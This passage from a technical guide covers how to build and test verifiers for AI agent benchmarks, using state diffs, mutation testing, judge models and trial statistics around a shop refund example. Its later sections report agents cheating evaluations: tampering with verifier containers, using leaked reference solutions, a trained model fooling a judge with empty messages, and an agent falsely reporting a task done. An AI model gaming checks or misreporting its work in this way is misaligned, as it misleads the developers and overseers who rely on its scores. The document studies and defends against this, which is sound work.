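Pysklo and colleagues use this method in Agent-Diff, which has 224 tasks on copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Let *T*₀ be a table before the run and *T*₁ the same table afterwards. The diff has three parts:

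- added = *T*₁ ∖ *T*₀
- deleted = *T*₀ ∖ *T*₁
- modified = {(*x*, *x′*) : *x* and *x′* have the same key, and *x* ≠ *x′*}

Here *x* is a record in *T*₀, *x′* is a record in *T*₁, and the key is the record's permanent identifier, such as an order number. If the first two lines compare whole records, a modified order will also count as one deletion and one addition. A program should therefore compare only the keys in those two lines:

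```python
def diff(before, after):      # each maps a key to a record
    added = after.keys() - before.keys()
    deleted = before.keys() - after.keys()
    modified = {k for k in before.keys() & after.keys()
                if before[k] != after[k]}
    return added, deleted, modified
```

The task designer then writes assertions about the diff. Each assertion specifies the type of change, the table, conditions on the record's fields, and the expected number of matching changes. The designer also lists fields to ignore because they would differ between two correct runs, such as the time of the last update.

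Agent-Diff applies a closed-world rule, under which any change that doesn't match an assertion fails the task unless it affects only ignored fields. This enforces the frame condition without requiring the test author to foresee every side effect.

Pysklo and colleagues also score partial success as the share of assertions that hold, or zero if the run has an unexplained change. The best of the nine models they tested, all now old, scored 88.1 out of 100 but passed only 76% of the tasks. In one calendar run, the agent created new calendars and set their permissions but never deleted the old calendar, then reported that everything was done. It scored 87.5% but failed the task.

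### The diff of a refund

For the refund task, three assertions are enough:

| Assertion | Type of change | Table | Conditions | Expected count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | Added | Refunds | Order 1042, $60 | 1 |
| Status | Modified | Orders | Order 1042, from delivered to refunded | 1 |
| Email | Added | Sent emails | Addressed to the customer | 1 |

The only ignored field is the time at which each order was last updated. Here is the diff of a correct run beside that of a run with a duplicate refund:

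| | Correct run | Duplicate refund |
|---|---|---|
| Added refunds | R1: order 1042, $60 | R1: order 1042, $60; R2: order 1042, $60 |
| Modified orders | 1042: delivered to refunded | 1042: delivered to refunded |
| Added emails | One | One |
| Deleted records | None | None |
| Refund assertion | Holds (1 match) | **Fails (2 matches)** |
| Status assertion | Holds | Holds |
| Email assertion | Holds | Holds |
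| Unexplained changes | None | None |

The expected count catches the duplicate, but the closed-world rule doesn't, because R2 meets the conditions of the refund assertion and so counts as explained. If the agent refunds order 1043 as well, all three assertions hold, but the extra refund and the new status of order 1043 match none of them, so only the closed-world rule fails the run.

Each refund needs its own key, or the test will count two identical refunds as one. The closed-world rule should also apply to individual fields. If the agent refunds order 1042 and also changes its delivery address, the order still matches the status assertion, and a program that looks only at whole records would accept the new address.

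The designs give different verdicts on the same runs. In this table, the reference database includes the text of emails, and the simple assertions require only that order 1042 is refunded and that a confirmation exists:

| Run | Reference database | Simple assertions | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, but the email has different wording | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Duplicate refund for order 1042 | Fail | Pass | Fail |
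| Refund for order 1043 as well | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| The refund tool also closes ticket 77 | Pass | Pass | Fail |

*τ-bench* requires the final database to be identical to the reference, so a change to any unrelated record fails the run, although Pysklo and colleagues write that it doesn't check for such changes. The advantages of a diff are that it can allow different wording, doesn't rely on the tools to produce the expected result, and shows which change was wrong. In the last row of the table, the developer can use the diff to trace the fault to the tool rather than the agent.

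A closed-world rule, like an authorization set, can reject harmless changes. If an approval request is optional, the assertion must allow zero or one request, which an exact count can't express.

Free text is harder to check, because a condition such as "contains the word quiet" also accepts "no need for a quiet room". *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a test from Apple for agents that work with images, measures similarity instead. It pairs each final record with the expected record it most resembles. Identifiers must match exactly, while text gets credit for overlapping wording.

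A high similarity score can hide a serious error. For example, a refund of $600 for order 1042 has every field right except the amount. GPT-5.4 had the highest average similarity of the models tested, 0.865 out of 1, but fully succeeded in only 41.5% of tasks. A language model judged success separately and also considered the agent's conduct, so near misses in the records explain only part of the gap.

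### What the final records leave out

A diff can miss a wrong refund that the agent later reversed. If the payment service deletes cancelled refunds from its table, the diff is the same as for a correct run, even though the bank may already have notified the customer. To catch the error, the verifier needs rules for checking the service's event log.

*ToolSandbox* (2024), the older test on which Apple's is based, attaches such rules to individual tasks and calls them milestones and minefields. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), milestones cover intermediate and final results, and minefields cover forbidden events. For the refund task, looking up order 1042 would be a milestone, and refunding order 1043 would be a minefield even if the agent later reversed the refund.

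*τ-bench* acknowledges a similar gap. An agent can get full marks for a return even if it breaks the shop's policy by not asking the customer to confirm it.

A diff doesn't show what the agent read or disclosed, such as another customer's address repeated in the chat, so the harness should log every read and save everything that leaves the system, including chat messages, emails and requests to websites. A tester can also put an invented address in the other customer's record and search the outgoing text for it. A match proves a leak, but the search can miss one if the agent rewords the address.

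Some effects happen after the verifier has finished, such as an email the agent scheduled for the next day. To catch these, the verifier can read the records again later or use a simulated clock. The snapshot should also include scheduled jobs and automatic rules. If an agent handles one complaint by creating a rule that refunds every late order, the diff will then show the rule as an unexplained change before any refunds are issued.

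The agent's messages to the customer need a separate check. *τ-bench* searches them for the required text, which takes little compute and is repeatable but can pass a wrong answer. If an agent told Mei Davis that returning the bottle would save $41.64 and the exchange $54.04, it would have swapped the amounts, but the search would still find both.

For such cases, ThinkingBox adds its narrow question to a second model. The quiet-room test needs only two assertions:

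```python
assert final_database_hash == correct_database_hash
assert judge.yes_or_no(
    reply, "Does the reply say the preference is subject to availability?")
```

Ma and colleagues' judge checks much more. It reads the whole run, including the tool results, and decides whether the agent completed the task, followed instructions, used its tools properly, caused no side effects and gave accurate information. On 100 runs, it agreed with the majority of three human experts 86% of the time. It passed only 2 of the 56 runs the experts judged failures but failed 12 of the 44 they passed, so a team that relied on it would underestimate its agent.

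In Microsoft's analysis of failed ThinkingBox runs, tool errors and failed lookups from which the agent didn't recover were the main cause of 77.5% of failures. Another 12.1% of the failed runs made a wrong change, and 2.5% never attempted the required one. Poor replies were the main cause of only 7.9%, but this figure may understate how often messages are misleading because the analysis excludes runs that passed. If a task doesn't test the reply, a run with the right records passes even when its message is misleading.

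### When you can't read or reset the records

A tester may be able to read a service's records but not reset them, which is common with a test account at an outside company. Ordinary code can still compare the relevant records before and after each trial, provided nobody else uses the account at the same time. Each trial also needs a new order, because the refund from the previous trial will still be in the records.

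If the service has no way to read its records, or doesn't exist yet, the tester can build a simulation, but this is expensive. AppWorld took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, describe a cheaper method from the payments company PayPal, in which language models take the place of the database:

1. The author writes a scenario with the customer's goal, the starting records, the expected final records and the expected behaviour of the agent.
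2. When the agent calls a tool, a language model makes up the result from the starting records and the current state.
3. After each call, another model reads the whole run so far and writes out what the records should now contain. This is the proxy state. A change counts only if the tool reported success.
4. At the end, a judge model compares the proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario.

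For a refund of order 1042, the proxy state might start as "status: delivered, refunds: none" and end as "status: refunded, refunds: $60". The model infers the state from the full run each time, so one mistake doesn't carry over into every later state.

Chuang and colleagues report that people and the judge agreed more than 90% of the time. This seems to be an average over three questions, which comes to 90.7%. They agreed 94.7% of the time on whether the simulated tools had made something up, 94.7% on whether the simulated customer had, and 82.7% on whether the agent had completed the task. The last figure is the one that matters for a verifier. The sample was small, at 50 conversations. In a separate check of 50 proxy states from the middle of runs, people judged 92% correct.

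When Chuang and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the completion rates of five agents fell by 5 to 12 percentage points. GPT-5's own rate as an agent fell from 86% to 76%. The ranking of the five agents didn't change, so the method is better for choosing between models than for estimating how many refunds will go through.

A proxy state can contain only information from the transcript. With a real payment service, it would omit a refund whose confirmation got lost and include one that the service confirmed but never paid. Ticket 77 would stay open in the proxy state if the refund tool closed it without reporting it. The method can therefore test an agent's decisions but not the tools, and it can enforce the frame condition only for changes that the tools report.

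### Judges that inspect the environment

A judge model can do better if it has tools of its own. It can open the file that the agent says it wrote or query the database that the agent changed. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AJ-Bench*, tested how much this helps, using 516 recorded runs of 155 tasks. For tasks with files, databases and office software, they rebuilt the final state by replaying the agent's actions, and then let the judge explore it. The table gives each judge's F1 score in percent:

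| Task | GPT-5 mini, no tools | GPT-5 mini, with tools | DeepSeek V3.2, no tools | DeepSeek V3.2, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 60.4 | 67.5 | 60.3 | 72.6 |
| Postgres database | 65.5 | 67.3 | 66.3 | 72.7 |
| PowerPoint | 45.1 | 76.3 | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| Word | 48.4 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 78.6 |
| Excel | 64.4 | 81.9 | 70.1 | 79.7 |
| Average, including web searches | 59.0 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

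Access to tools raised both judges' scores by about 13 points on average. More rounds of inspection also raised scores, but higher reasoning effort didn't always help. GPT-5 mini averaged 76.0 with medium effort and 73.8 with high.

The scores are still low for a verifier. If half the runs in a set are successes, a judge that passes every run gets an F1 of 67%. Shi and colleagues describe their file and database runs as balanced, so GPT-5 mini's 67.3% on Postgres is barely better than passing every run. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 75.1% without tools, higher than GPT-5 mini's average with tools. All these models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

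The Postgres result also shows that such a judge is a poor choice when a verifier program already exists. Shi and colleagues took the right answers for these tasks from existing verifier programs, then corrected them by hand. A judge can at best match such a program's result, at a higher cost and with some variation between runs. The gains were largest for PowerPoint, where the result is a document and you can't tell much about how it looks from a transcript of clicks.

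A judge with tools can also change the state it is supposed to inspect, so it should get read-only access, and the harness should save the final records before the judge starts. If the tester can't reset a service, replaying the agent's actions would repeat their effects, including any refunds, so the judge has to inspect the original records.

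## How do you know the checker itself is right?

A verifier is a program, so it can have bugs. If a refund verifier checks for "at least one refund" where the task needs "exactly one", every duplicate refund will pass, and the error won't be visible in the scores.

A false pass is a wrong outcome that the verifier accepts, and a false fail is a right outcome that it rejects. False passes let a faulty agent reach customers, while false fails make a good agent look bad and send developers after bugs that don't exist. The two can cancel out in the success rate. Suppose 90 of 100 refund runs are correct, and the verifier rejects 5 of these but accepts 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The measured success rate is 90%, which matches the true rate, even though half of the wrong runs passed. To find such errors, a tester has to try the verifier on runs whose correct verdict is known.

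### Altering a correct run

Mutation testing is an established way to find out how good a set of software tests is. A programmer makes a small change to a working program, such as turning "less than" into "greater than", and runs the tests again. If they all still pass, they are too weak to catch that fault. The same idea works for a verifier, except that the tester alters a correct run instead of a program:

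1. Carry out the tool calls of the reference solution in a fresh environment. The verifier must accept the result.
2. Reset the environment and repeat the calls with one change.
3. Read the services' own records to confirm that the result is now wrong.
4. Run the verifier and see whether it objects.

A script makes all the tool calls, so testing the checker doesn't require a model. Some of the scripted runs should be correct but differ from the reference run, because a checker that rejects everything would pass a test made up only of faulty runs.

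Here are the verdicts of three possible verifiers on five variants of the refund run. In the last variant, the agent lists both of the customer's orders first and reads order 1042 again after the refund. Wrong verdicts are in bold.

| Variant | Correct verdict | "Order 1042 has a refund" | Calls match a stored sequence | State diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
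| Omit the email | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Refund $50 | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Refund twice | Fail | **Pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Correct run by another route | Pass | Pass | **Fail** | Pass |

The stored sequence gets four of the five right, but so would a verifier that rejects every run. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, therefore score verifiers with

score = (% of right runs accepted) + (% of wrong runs rejected) − 100.

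A perfect verifier scores 100. Both the stored sequence and the verifier that rejects everything score 0 + 100 − 100 = 0.

The whole test is short:

```python
LOOK, PAY, MAIL = lookup(1042), refund(1042, 60), email()

RUNS = {   # tool calls, refunds paid, emails sent, correct verdict
    "do nothing":   ([], [], 0, False),
    "no email":     ([LOOK, PAY], [60], 0, False),
    "refund $50":   ([LOOK, refund(1042, 50), MAIL], [50], 1, False),
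    "refund twice": ([LOOK, PAY, PAY, MAIL], [60, 60], 1, False),
    "other route":  ([list_orders(), LOOK, PAY, LOOK, MAIL], [60], 1, True),
}

def test_verifier():
    for name, (calls, refunds, emails, verdict) in RUNS.items():
        shop = fresh_shop()
        shop.run(calls)
        assert shop.payment_log() == refunds, name
        assert shop.emails_sent() == emails, name
        assert verify(shop) == verdict, name
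```

The first two assertions carry out step 3. If the payment service treated the second refund request as a retry and paid only once, the "refund twice" run would end with the right result, and the verifier should accept it. Without the check on the payment log, the tester would mistakenly report a bug in the verifier.

Such harmless changes are common. In *Veritas*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested the official verifiers of several benchmarks with altered runs. On 33 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, they cut short the reference solutions or damaged their output files in 133 ways, and the official tests accepted 44 of the results. They examined these 44 and found that 34 still met every requirement of the task, while the other ten were false passes.

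Where a task allows some tolerance, some variants should fall just inside it and others just outside. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested numerical results this way, shifting a reference value by 0.99 and 1.01 times the permitted error. Its calibrated verifier accepted all 7,065 valid results and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones. A refund has no tolerance, so $59.99 should fail.

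Another useful test of the checker is a correct run of the wrong task. *Screen2Bench* (2026), which builds tests for agents that operate a computer screen, requires that completing one task never earns credit for another. In the shop example, the script would refund order 1043 correctly and submit the result to the verifier for order 1042, which should reject it.

### Weakening the verifier on purpose

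The five variants may leave part of the verifier untested. To find out, a tester can weaken one check at a time and see whether any variant now gets a different verdict. Yin and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both include this step. For the state diff of the refund task, it gives:

| Change to the verifier | Variant that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Accept any number of refunds for order 1042 above zero | Refund twice |
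| Accept any amount | Refund $50 |
| Make the email optional | Omit the email |
| Stop rejecting unexplained changes | None |

The last row exposes a gap in the test suite. None of the five variants changes a record unrelated to the task, so a developer could delete the closed-world rule by accident and every test would still pass. A sixth variant, in which the agent also refunds order 1043, fills the gap.

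Yin and colleagues also look for pairs of runs that give a verifier identical information but need opposite verdicts. No verifier can judge both correctly. For example, a correct run and a run that issued a duplicate refund and then reversed it end with the same balances. A verifier that checks only final balances can't tell them apart, so it also needs the payment log.

These checks found serious faults in published tests. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks from existing benchmarks and dropped 45 because of defects in their verifiers. In 35 Terminal-Bench tasks, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

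### What two benchmarks let through

*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) applied mutation testing to 48 AppWorld tasks and 39 WorkArena tasks. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and place orders in ServiceNow, a business software platform. Some of the altered runs left out work or entered a wrong value. Others did everything the task required and then changed something else. A separate program inspected the saved records before the official verifier returned its result.

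| Change to the correct run | Benchmark | Runs | Rejected | Confirmed false passes | Other passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong work | AppWorld | 168 | 168 | 0 | 0 |
| Missing or wrong work | WorkArena | 93 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Last change repeated | AppWorld | 48 | 9 | 6 | 33 |
| Extra field filled in | WorkArena | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

The verifiers rejected every omission and wrong value that left a wrong result. In the nine cases that passed, the form's default was already the value the task asked for, so leaving the field unchanged still gave the right result. In the 33 other AppWorld passes, repeating the call added no further write. Abrich leaves these passes unconfirmed because the inspection counted writes without comparing their values.

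All the confirmed false passes broke the frame condition, the requirement that nothing changes beyond what the task calls for. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who haven't paid their share of a dinner. The reference solution sends three requests. Abrich's altered run sent the last one twice, so one coworker received two requests for the same money. AppWorld's tests match each new request to an expected share by looking up the recipient. Both requests to that coworker matched the same entry, and no test counted the requests. In the other affected task type, an agent could add the same song to a queue twice and still pass.

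The repair added one assertion for each task type. The first requires exactly one new request for every coworker who still owes money, and the second requires the queue to grow by exactly the requested number of songs. The repaired tests rejected all six duplicates and accepted all six correct runs. They also accepted all 13 earlier agent runs that the original tests had passed, but in one of these the agent had started playing music without being asked, which a count of songs can't detect.

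WorkArena does check for extra changes. A script in the web page sets a flag when the agent edits a field outside the task, but submitting the form usually loads a new page, which clears the flag before the verifier reads it. When Abrich called the verifier once after submission, all 36 runs with an extra edited field passed.

Checking after every field entry helped only partly. A browser registers a change to a text field when the user leaves it, so if the agent filled an extra text field last, the flag could not appear until submission. The verifier still passed all eight runs in which the agent filled a text or similar field last. Abrich then stored the flag outside the page, and the repaired verifier rejected all 12 altered runs and accepted all 12 correct ones.

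Abrich read the verifiers' code first and chose changes that were likely to get through, so the pass rates for runs with an extra change (100% on WorkArena, 6 out of 48 on AppWorld) shouldn't be read as general rates. The runs also aren't independent. AppWorld builds three versions of each task from one template, and the versions nearly always got the same verdict, so the six duplicates amount to two faults. The 36 WorkArena runs cover 12 fields on two kinds of form, and another 48 planned comparisons gave no usable result.

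Of 249 older AppWorld runs that created a payment request, 29 repeated the call with identical content. All 29 failed their tests for one reason or another. But those runs came from other tasks, so they don't show what would happen on the tasks whose tests don't count the requests. The missing check could matter more in training, where a model gets a reward for each pass. Three published training methods use a set of tasks that includes the payment requests, and would give a duplicate the same reward as a correct run. Nobody has tested whether a model trained this way sends more duplicates.

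### Tasks that accept doing nothing

Zhang and colleagues ran a broader audit of *τ²-bench*. For each of 146 airline and banking tasks, a program generated variants of the reference solution. Some were near misses, which left out one step or changed one argument to a neighbouring value, and the verifier should reject these. Others were equivalent runs, which added something harmless, such as an extra lookup, and the verifier should accept these.

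| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Every verdict was right | 89 |
| The verifier rejected an empty run but accepted at least one near miss | 33 |
| The database comparison accepted an empty run | 24 |

The verifiers for 57 tasks were therefore too weak to reject some wrong runs. In the group of 33, the verifiers rejected an average of 53% of the near misses per task.

The 24 tasks in the last row have a different problem. Their reference solutions leave the database unchanged, for example because the agent should refuse the request. An agent that does nothing therefore leaves the same database as one that looks up the booking, finds that the policy forbids the change and explains why. On 23 of the 24 tasks, the verifier checked only the database, so an empty run got full marks. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* had already reported this fault in the original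 *τ-bench* in 2025.

The shop would have the same problem with a customer who asks for a refund that the policy doesn't allow. Its verifier should check for positive evidence of a correct refusal, such as a lookup in the transcript and a reply that gives the reason. Every task's tests should include the "do nothing" variant, because it takes almost no work to write and exposes this fault immediately.

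In the audit, no *τ²-bench* task rejected an equivalent run. But the harmless additions in those runs didn't change the final records, so the audit couldn't detect a verifier that rejects a different but equally good outcome.

Checkers outside customer service also accept wrong work. DeepSWE is a set of programming tasks with handwritten verifiers, which Zhang and colleagues consider the strongest they examined. They removed one block of changes at a time from each reference solution, which always left it incomplete. In 36 of 106 tasks, the verifier still gave full marks to at least one incomplete solution. An evaluator in another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, compared five totals but never checked which customer each transaction belonged to, so it gave full marks to work that assigned every transaction to "unknown customer".

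Verifiers that rely on a language model need to be tested on the same run more than once. MCP-Atlas, which tests agents on tool use, has a model judge the answers to all 500 of its tasks. When given identical input twice at temperature zero, the judge changed its verdict on 72 tasks.

### When a model writes the verifier

Writing a verifier by hand takes time, so developers may want a coding agent to do it. Yin and colleagues asked 19 models to write a verifier for each of 222 tasks, given the task's instructions and environment. They then tested these verifiers on 4,993 hidden cases, including correct solutions that used other methods and deliberate attempts to fool the verifier.

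Depending on the model, the verifiers rejected 79% to 96% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 21% to 70% of the right ones. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, rejecting 94.6% of wrong solutions and accepting 67.4% of right ones.

Verifiers that rejected everything accounted for 88% to 96% of all false fails in the records of nine models that Yin and colleagues analysed. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a list of permitted tools but left out a read-only query that the task allowed, so its verifier rejected all nine correct solutions. The model had tested the verifier, but its test run omitted the same query. That test also failed, because the model had used up its allowance for running tests, and the model submitted the verifier anyway.

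Zhang and colleagues found the same tendency. Their system, Veritas, guides a coding agent as it writes a verifier. It lists the evidence the verifier will receive, supplies a library of rules for the field, and gives the agent nine principles, such as accepting correct work in an unexpected form. Even so, the resulting verifiers for Terminal-Bench accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The official, mostly handwritten verifiers they audited erred mainly by accepting wrong work instead.

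One of Veritas's rules, applicable to any verifier, is that the verifier relies on the records when both the records and the conversation bear on a requirement. In a banking task, the agent had to verify the customer's identity. A model-written verifier without this rule passed a run that had no identity check in the database, because the customer had mentioned her date of birth in the chat. The Veritas version looked for the database entry and rejected the run.

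It is less certain how much Veritas improves on an ordinary coding agent. On *τ²-bench*, its verifiers' agreement with the official verdicts scored 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, compared with 0.73 for Claude Code running the same model. But two runs of Claude Code in the same configuration differed by 0.08, more than the 0.06 gap between the two systems. Veritas's gains on Terminal-Bench were larger, partly because it delivered a working verifier more often.

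A shop that lets a model draft its refund verifier should test the verifier on the five variants before reading its code. The reference solution and the correct run that takes a different route matter most, since a model-written verifier is most likely to fail on those.

### Trying the verifier on real runs

All these variants reflect what somebody thought could go wrong. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this limit in *Gaia2*, a set of agent tests from Meta. Their verifier compares every change an agent makes with a reference, using exact matching for identifiers and a language model for free text. They first tested it on altered reference runs, some of which were still correct. These tests were quick to repeat during development, but they caught only behaviour that the researchers had anticipated, and an altered reference may not resemble anything a real agent does.

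The researchers therefore labelled 450 real agent runs by hand and compared the labels with the verdicts:

| | Agreement with the labels | Passes that were correct | Correct runs that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaia2's verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |
| A language model given all the criteria | 72% | 53% | 83% |

Nearly half of the passes from the language model alone were false. A team without the time to label 450 runs can still learn a lot from a small sample if it includes both passes and failures. Developers looking for bugs naturally read only the failures, so they never find false passes. Reading only the passes would miss successful runs that were marked as failures. Abrich cites an audit by Dong and colleagues of five benchmarks for agents that use computers, in which 15.3% of 150 sampled failures were really successes.

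A checker that was accurate on past runs may not be accurate on future ones. When Froger and colleagues used an early version of the verifier to train a model, the model learned to send messages that contained no useful answer but confused the verifier's language model into passing them. Adding a check on message style stopped this.

### Passes that the agent didn't earn

That model passed without doing the task. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) calls any pass that doesn't reflect a real solution an unearned pass. The term also covers honest mistakes that a weak verifier accepts. In the more worrying cases, the agent gets the answer from somewhere it shouldn't or exploits a weakness in the scoring.

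Three kinds of study examine the problem, and their figures differ widely because they measure different things. In one kind, researchers build an attack themselves. Buntz (2026) reported in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that a program from the University of California, Berkeley, scored about 100% on six well-known agent benchmarks, 98% on a seventh and 73% on an eighth, without solving a single task. According to Zhang and colleagues, such attacks succeeded on three programming and command-line benchmarks because the verifier ran its tests in a container that the agent could modify, and relied on their output.

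Other researchers ask ordinary models to cheat. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave three leading models 1,860 command-line tasks and told them to pass without doing the work. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code, but they succeeded on 409 tasks, or 22%. A language model identified the successful attempts, and humans audited its work.

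These studies show that the behaviour is possible, but they don't measure how often it happens. The Berkeley program was built only to produce it, and Zeng and colleagues asked for it. Estimating how often agents do it without being told to takes a third kind of study, which searches the records of ordinary runs.

Hamin and Edelman searched AI agent logs for cheating in 2025 for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST. On two public benchmarks, they found each kind of successful cheating they identified in 0.1% to 0.3% of logs. On an internal test of cybersecurity skills, they found successful cheating in 4.8% of logs. These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss cases.

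More recent models don't support the conclusion that the problem is always rare. Luo and colleagues examined 3,810 passing runs and compared models on tasks that they had passed. On the programming benchmark SWE-Bench Pro, the results were:

| Model | Tasks passed | Tasks with at least one confirmed violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
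| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 |

Much of this happened because the reference solutions were left where an agent could find them. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPT-5.6 Sol had violations on only 13% of tasks. The table shows that the violation rate on a single benchmark can range from 0% to 73%, depending on the model and setup. It doesn't show how honest each model is, because the models ran under different settings, including different network access. A team can't take a rate from someone else's study, and a low rate with this year's model is weak evidence about the next.

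### Keeping the verifier out of the agent's reach

An agent therefore must not be able to change the verifier, the evidence the verifier uses or the correct answers, and it shouldn't be able to see the answers. WorkArena broke this rule because the only evidence of an extra change was in the page the agent was using, although no cheating was involved.

For the refund task, the rule has four parts:

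- The verifier runs outside the agent's container, after the agent has stopped.
- It reads the payment service's and mail server's own logs, not files or summaries from the agent.
- The agent's login can change refunds only through the refund tool.
- The expected records are stored where the agent can't read them.

A developer can test this the same way as other permissions. A script logs in as the agent and tries to open the verifier's files and to edit the refunds table directly. Both attempts should fail, and an ordinary refund through the tool should succeed.

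Zeng and colleagues measured how much separation helps. They moved the verifiers of 102 Terminal-Bench tasks into an isolated environment and copied over only the agent's expected output. A smaller model then alternated between searching for remaining weaknesses and repairing them, over several rounds. The researchers accepted a repair only if known good solutions still passed and a fresh agent could still solve the task. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5, as shares of its attempts:

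| | Original tasks | Verifier separated | After repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempts that passed | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attempts to cheat that succeeded | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| The same, when the agent could read the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Separation more than halved successful cheating and didn't hinder honest work. But it hardly helped against an agent that could read the verifier's code, because the agent could tailor its output to exploit whatever the code didn't check. Keeping the code private is sensible, but a team shouldn't depend on it. A verifier with fewer gaps is better protection, and mutation testing helps produce one.

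Isolating the verifier doesn't catch a duplicate refund either. Abrich points out that an agent that sends a second payment request never touches the verifier. The shop therefore needs an assertion that checks the number of refunds, as well as the separate container.

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* adds two habits that take little effort. The first is to state the rules in the task itself, because an agent may use a forbidden source only because its instructions didn't rule it out. CAISI found that its own instructions had left out some rules and stated others too broadly. The second is to have language models read the transcripts and pass suspicious ones to a person. CAISI's reviewing models raised many false alarms until CAISI gave them the intended solution. The shop already has that information in its reference solution, so a reviewer can look for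 successful refunds that reached the right records in some other way.

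## How many runs are needed, and how do the results become one decision?

The refund agent may succeed in one trial and fail in the next, even if the verifier is always right. So the shop has to decide how many trials to run and what to conclude when the results differ.

### Why one trial says little

In an extreme example from *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one model's scores on a single task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, although every run began from the same reset state. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that the agent could do most of the task or none of it.

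Averaging over many tasks makes the score steadier, but it still varies from run to run. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three models on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with two harnesses and two temperature settings. They ran each of the 12 combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, 60,000 trials in all. Each combination's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

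The scores also varied at temperature zero. In one pair of these runs, the model's reasoning was identical for 93 tokens, then continued with "Let me search" in the first run and "Let me check" in the second. In the first, the model looked in a single file and put its fix in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

The models are now old, but the study also shows how to calculate the number of repetitions a comparison needs. This table assumes the median variation in the study, a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference:

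| Real difference between two agents | Full runs of the benchmark for each agent |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 36 |
| 2 points | 9 |
| 5 points | 2 |
| 10 points | 1 |

Detecting a 2-point difference takes nine full runs of 500 trials each, or 4,500 trials per agent. A shop with only 50 refund tasks would need more runs, because an average over fewer tasks varies more.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

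Two measures describe how an agent performs over several attempts. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* trials succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all *k* succeed. If an agent succeeded in *c* of *m* trials of a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(*m* − *c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*) / C(*m*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*.

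If the refund agent succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, pass@1 and pass^1 are both 0.80. Of the 120 ways to choose three of the ten trials, 56 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or about 0.47. Pass@3 is 1 because, with only two failures, any three trials include a success.

Cubing the success rate of 0.80 would give 0.51 for pass^3. Estimates made this way are too high on average, because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the estimate more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it. The formula above is unbiased, meaning its errors average out to zero.

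A tester averages the results over all tasks in the suite. Suppose two agents each succeed in 80% of trials on ten tasks. The first always completes the same eight tasks and always fails the other two, so its pass^3 is 0.80. The second succeeds 80% of the time on every task, so its pass^3 is 0.51. The shop could send the two kinds of request that the first agent always fails to a person, but it couldn't tell in advance which requests the second agent would get wrong.

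In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, one model solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt and 52.9% at least once in five attempts, but only 15.5% in all five. Anthropic recommends pass@k (at least one success in k attempts) for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k (success in all k attempts) where users expect consistent behaviour. Pass@k is the wrong measure for refunds, because a failed first attempt may already have paid out money. If each customer makes one request, an agent with a success rate of 80% fails one customer in five, so the share of customers who get the right refund is the single-attempt success rate, not pass^3.

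### Rules that must never be broken

A shop can accept some failed refunds if a person handles them afterwards, but it can't accept an agent that refunds orders nobody mentioned. For a rule that the agent must never break, the shop needs to know how much it can conclude from a set of trials with no violations.

If an agent breaks a rule in a share *ε* of trials, the chance of seeing no violation in *N* independent trials is (1 − *ε*)^*N*. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for *ε* gives the highest violation rate that the clean trials leave open at 95% confidence:

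*ε* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*), or roughly 3/*N*.

| Clean trials | Highest violation rate not ruled out |
|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) stresses that this is a limit, not an estimate. An agent with ten clean trials probably breaks the rule less than a quarter of the time, but ten trials are too few to exclude a rate that high. Even at a rate of 0.1%, a shop that handles 10,000 refunds a year should expect about ten violations.

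The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The trials are independent of each other.
- The requests resemble those that customers will make, and the agent behaves as it would with real customers.
- The agent doesn't change. After a developer fixes a violation, the count starts again from zero.
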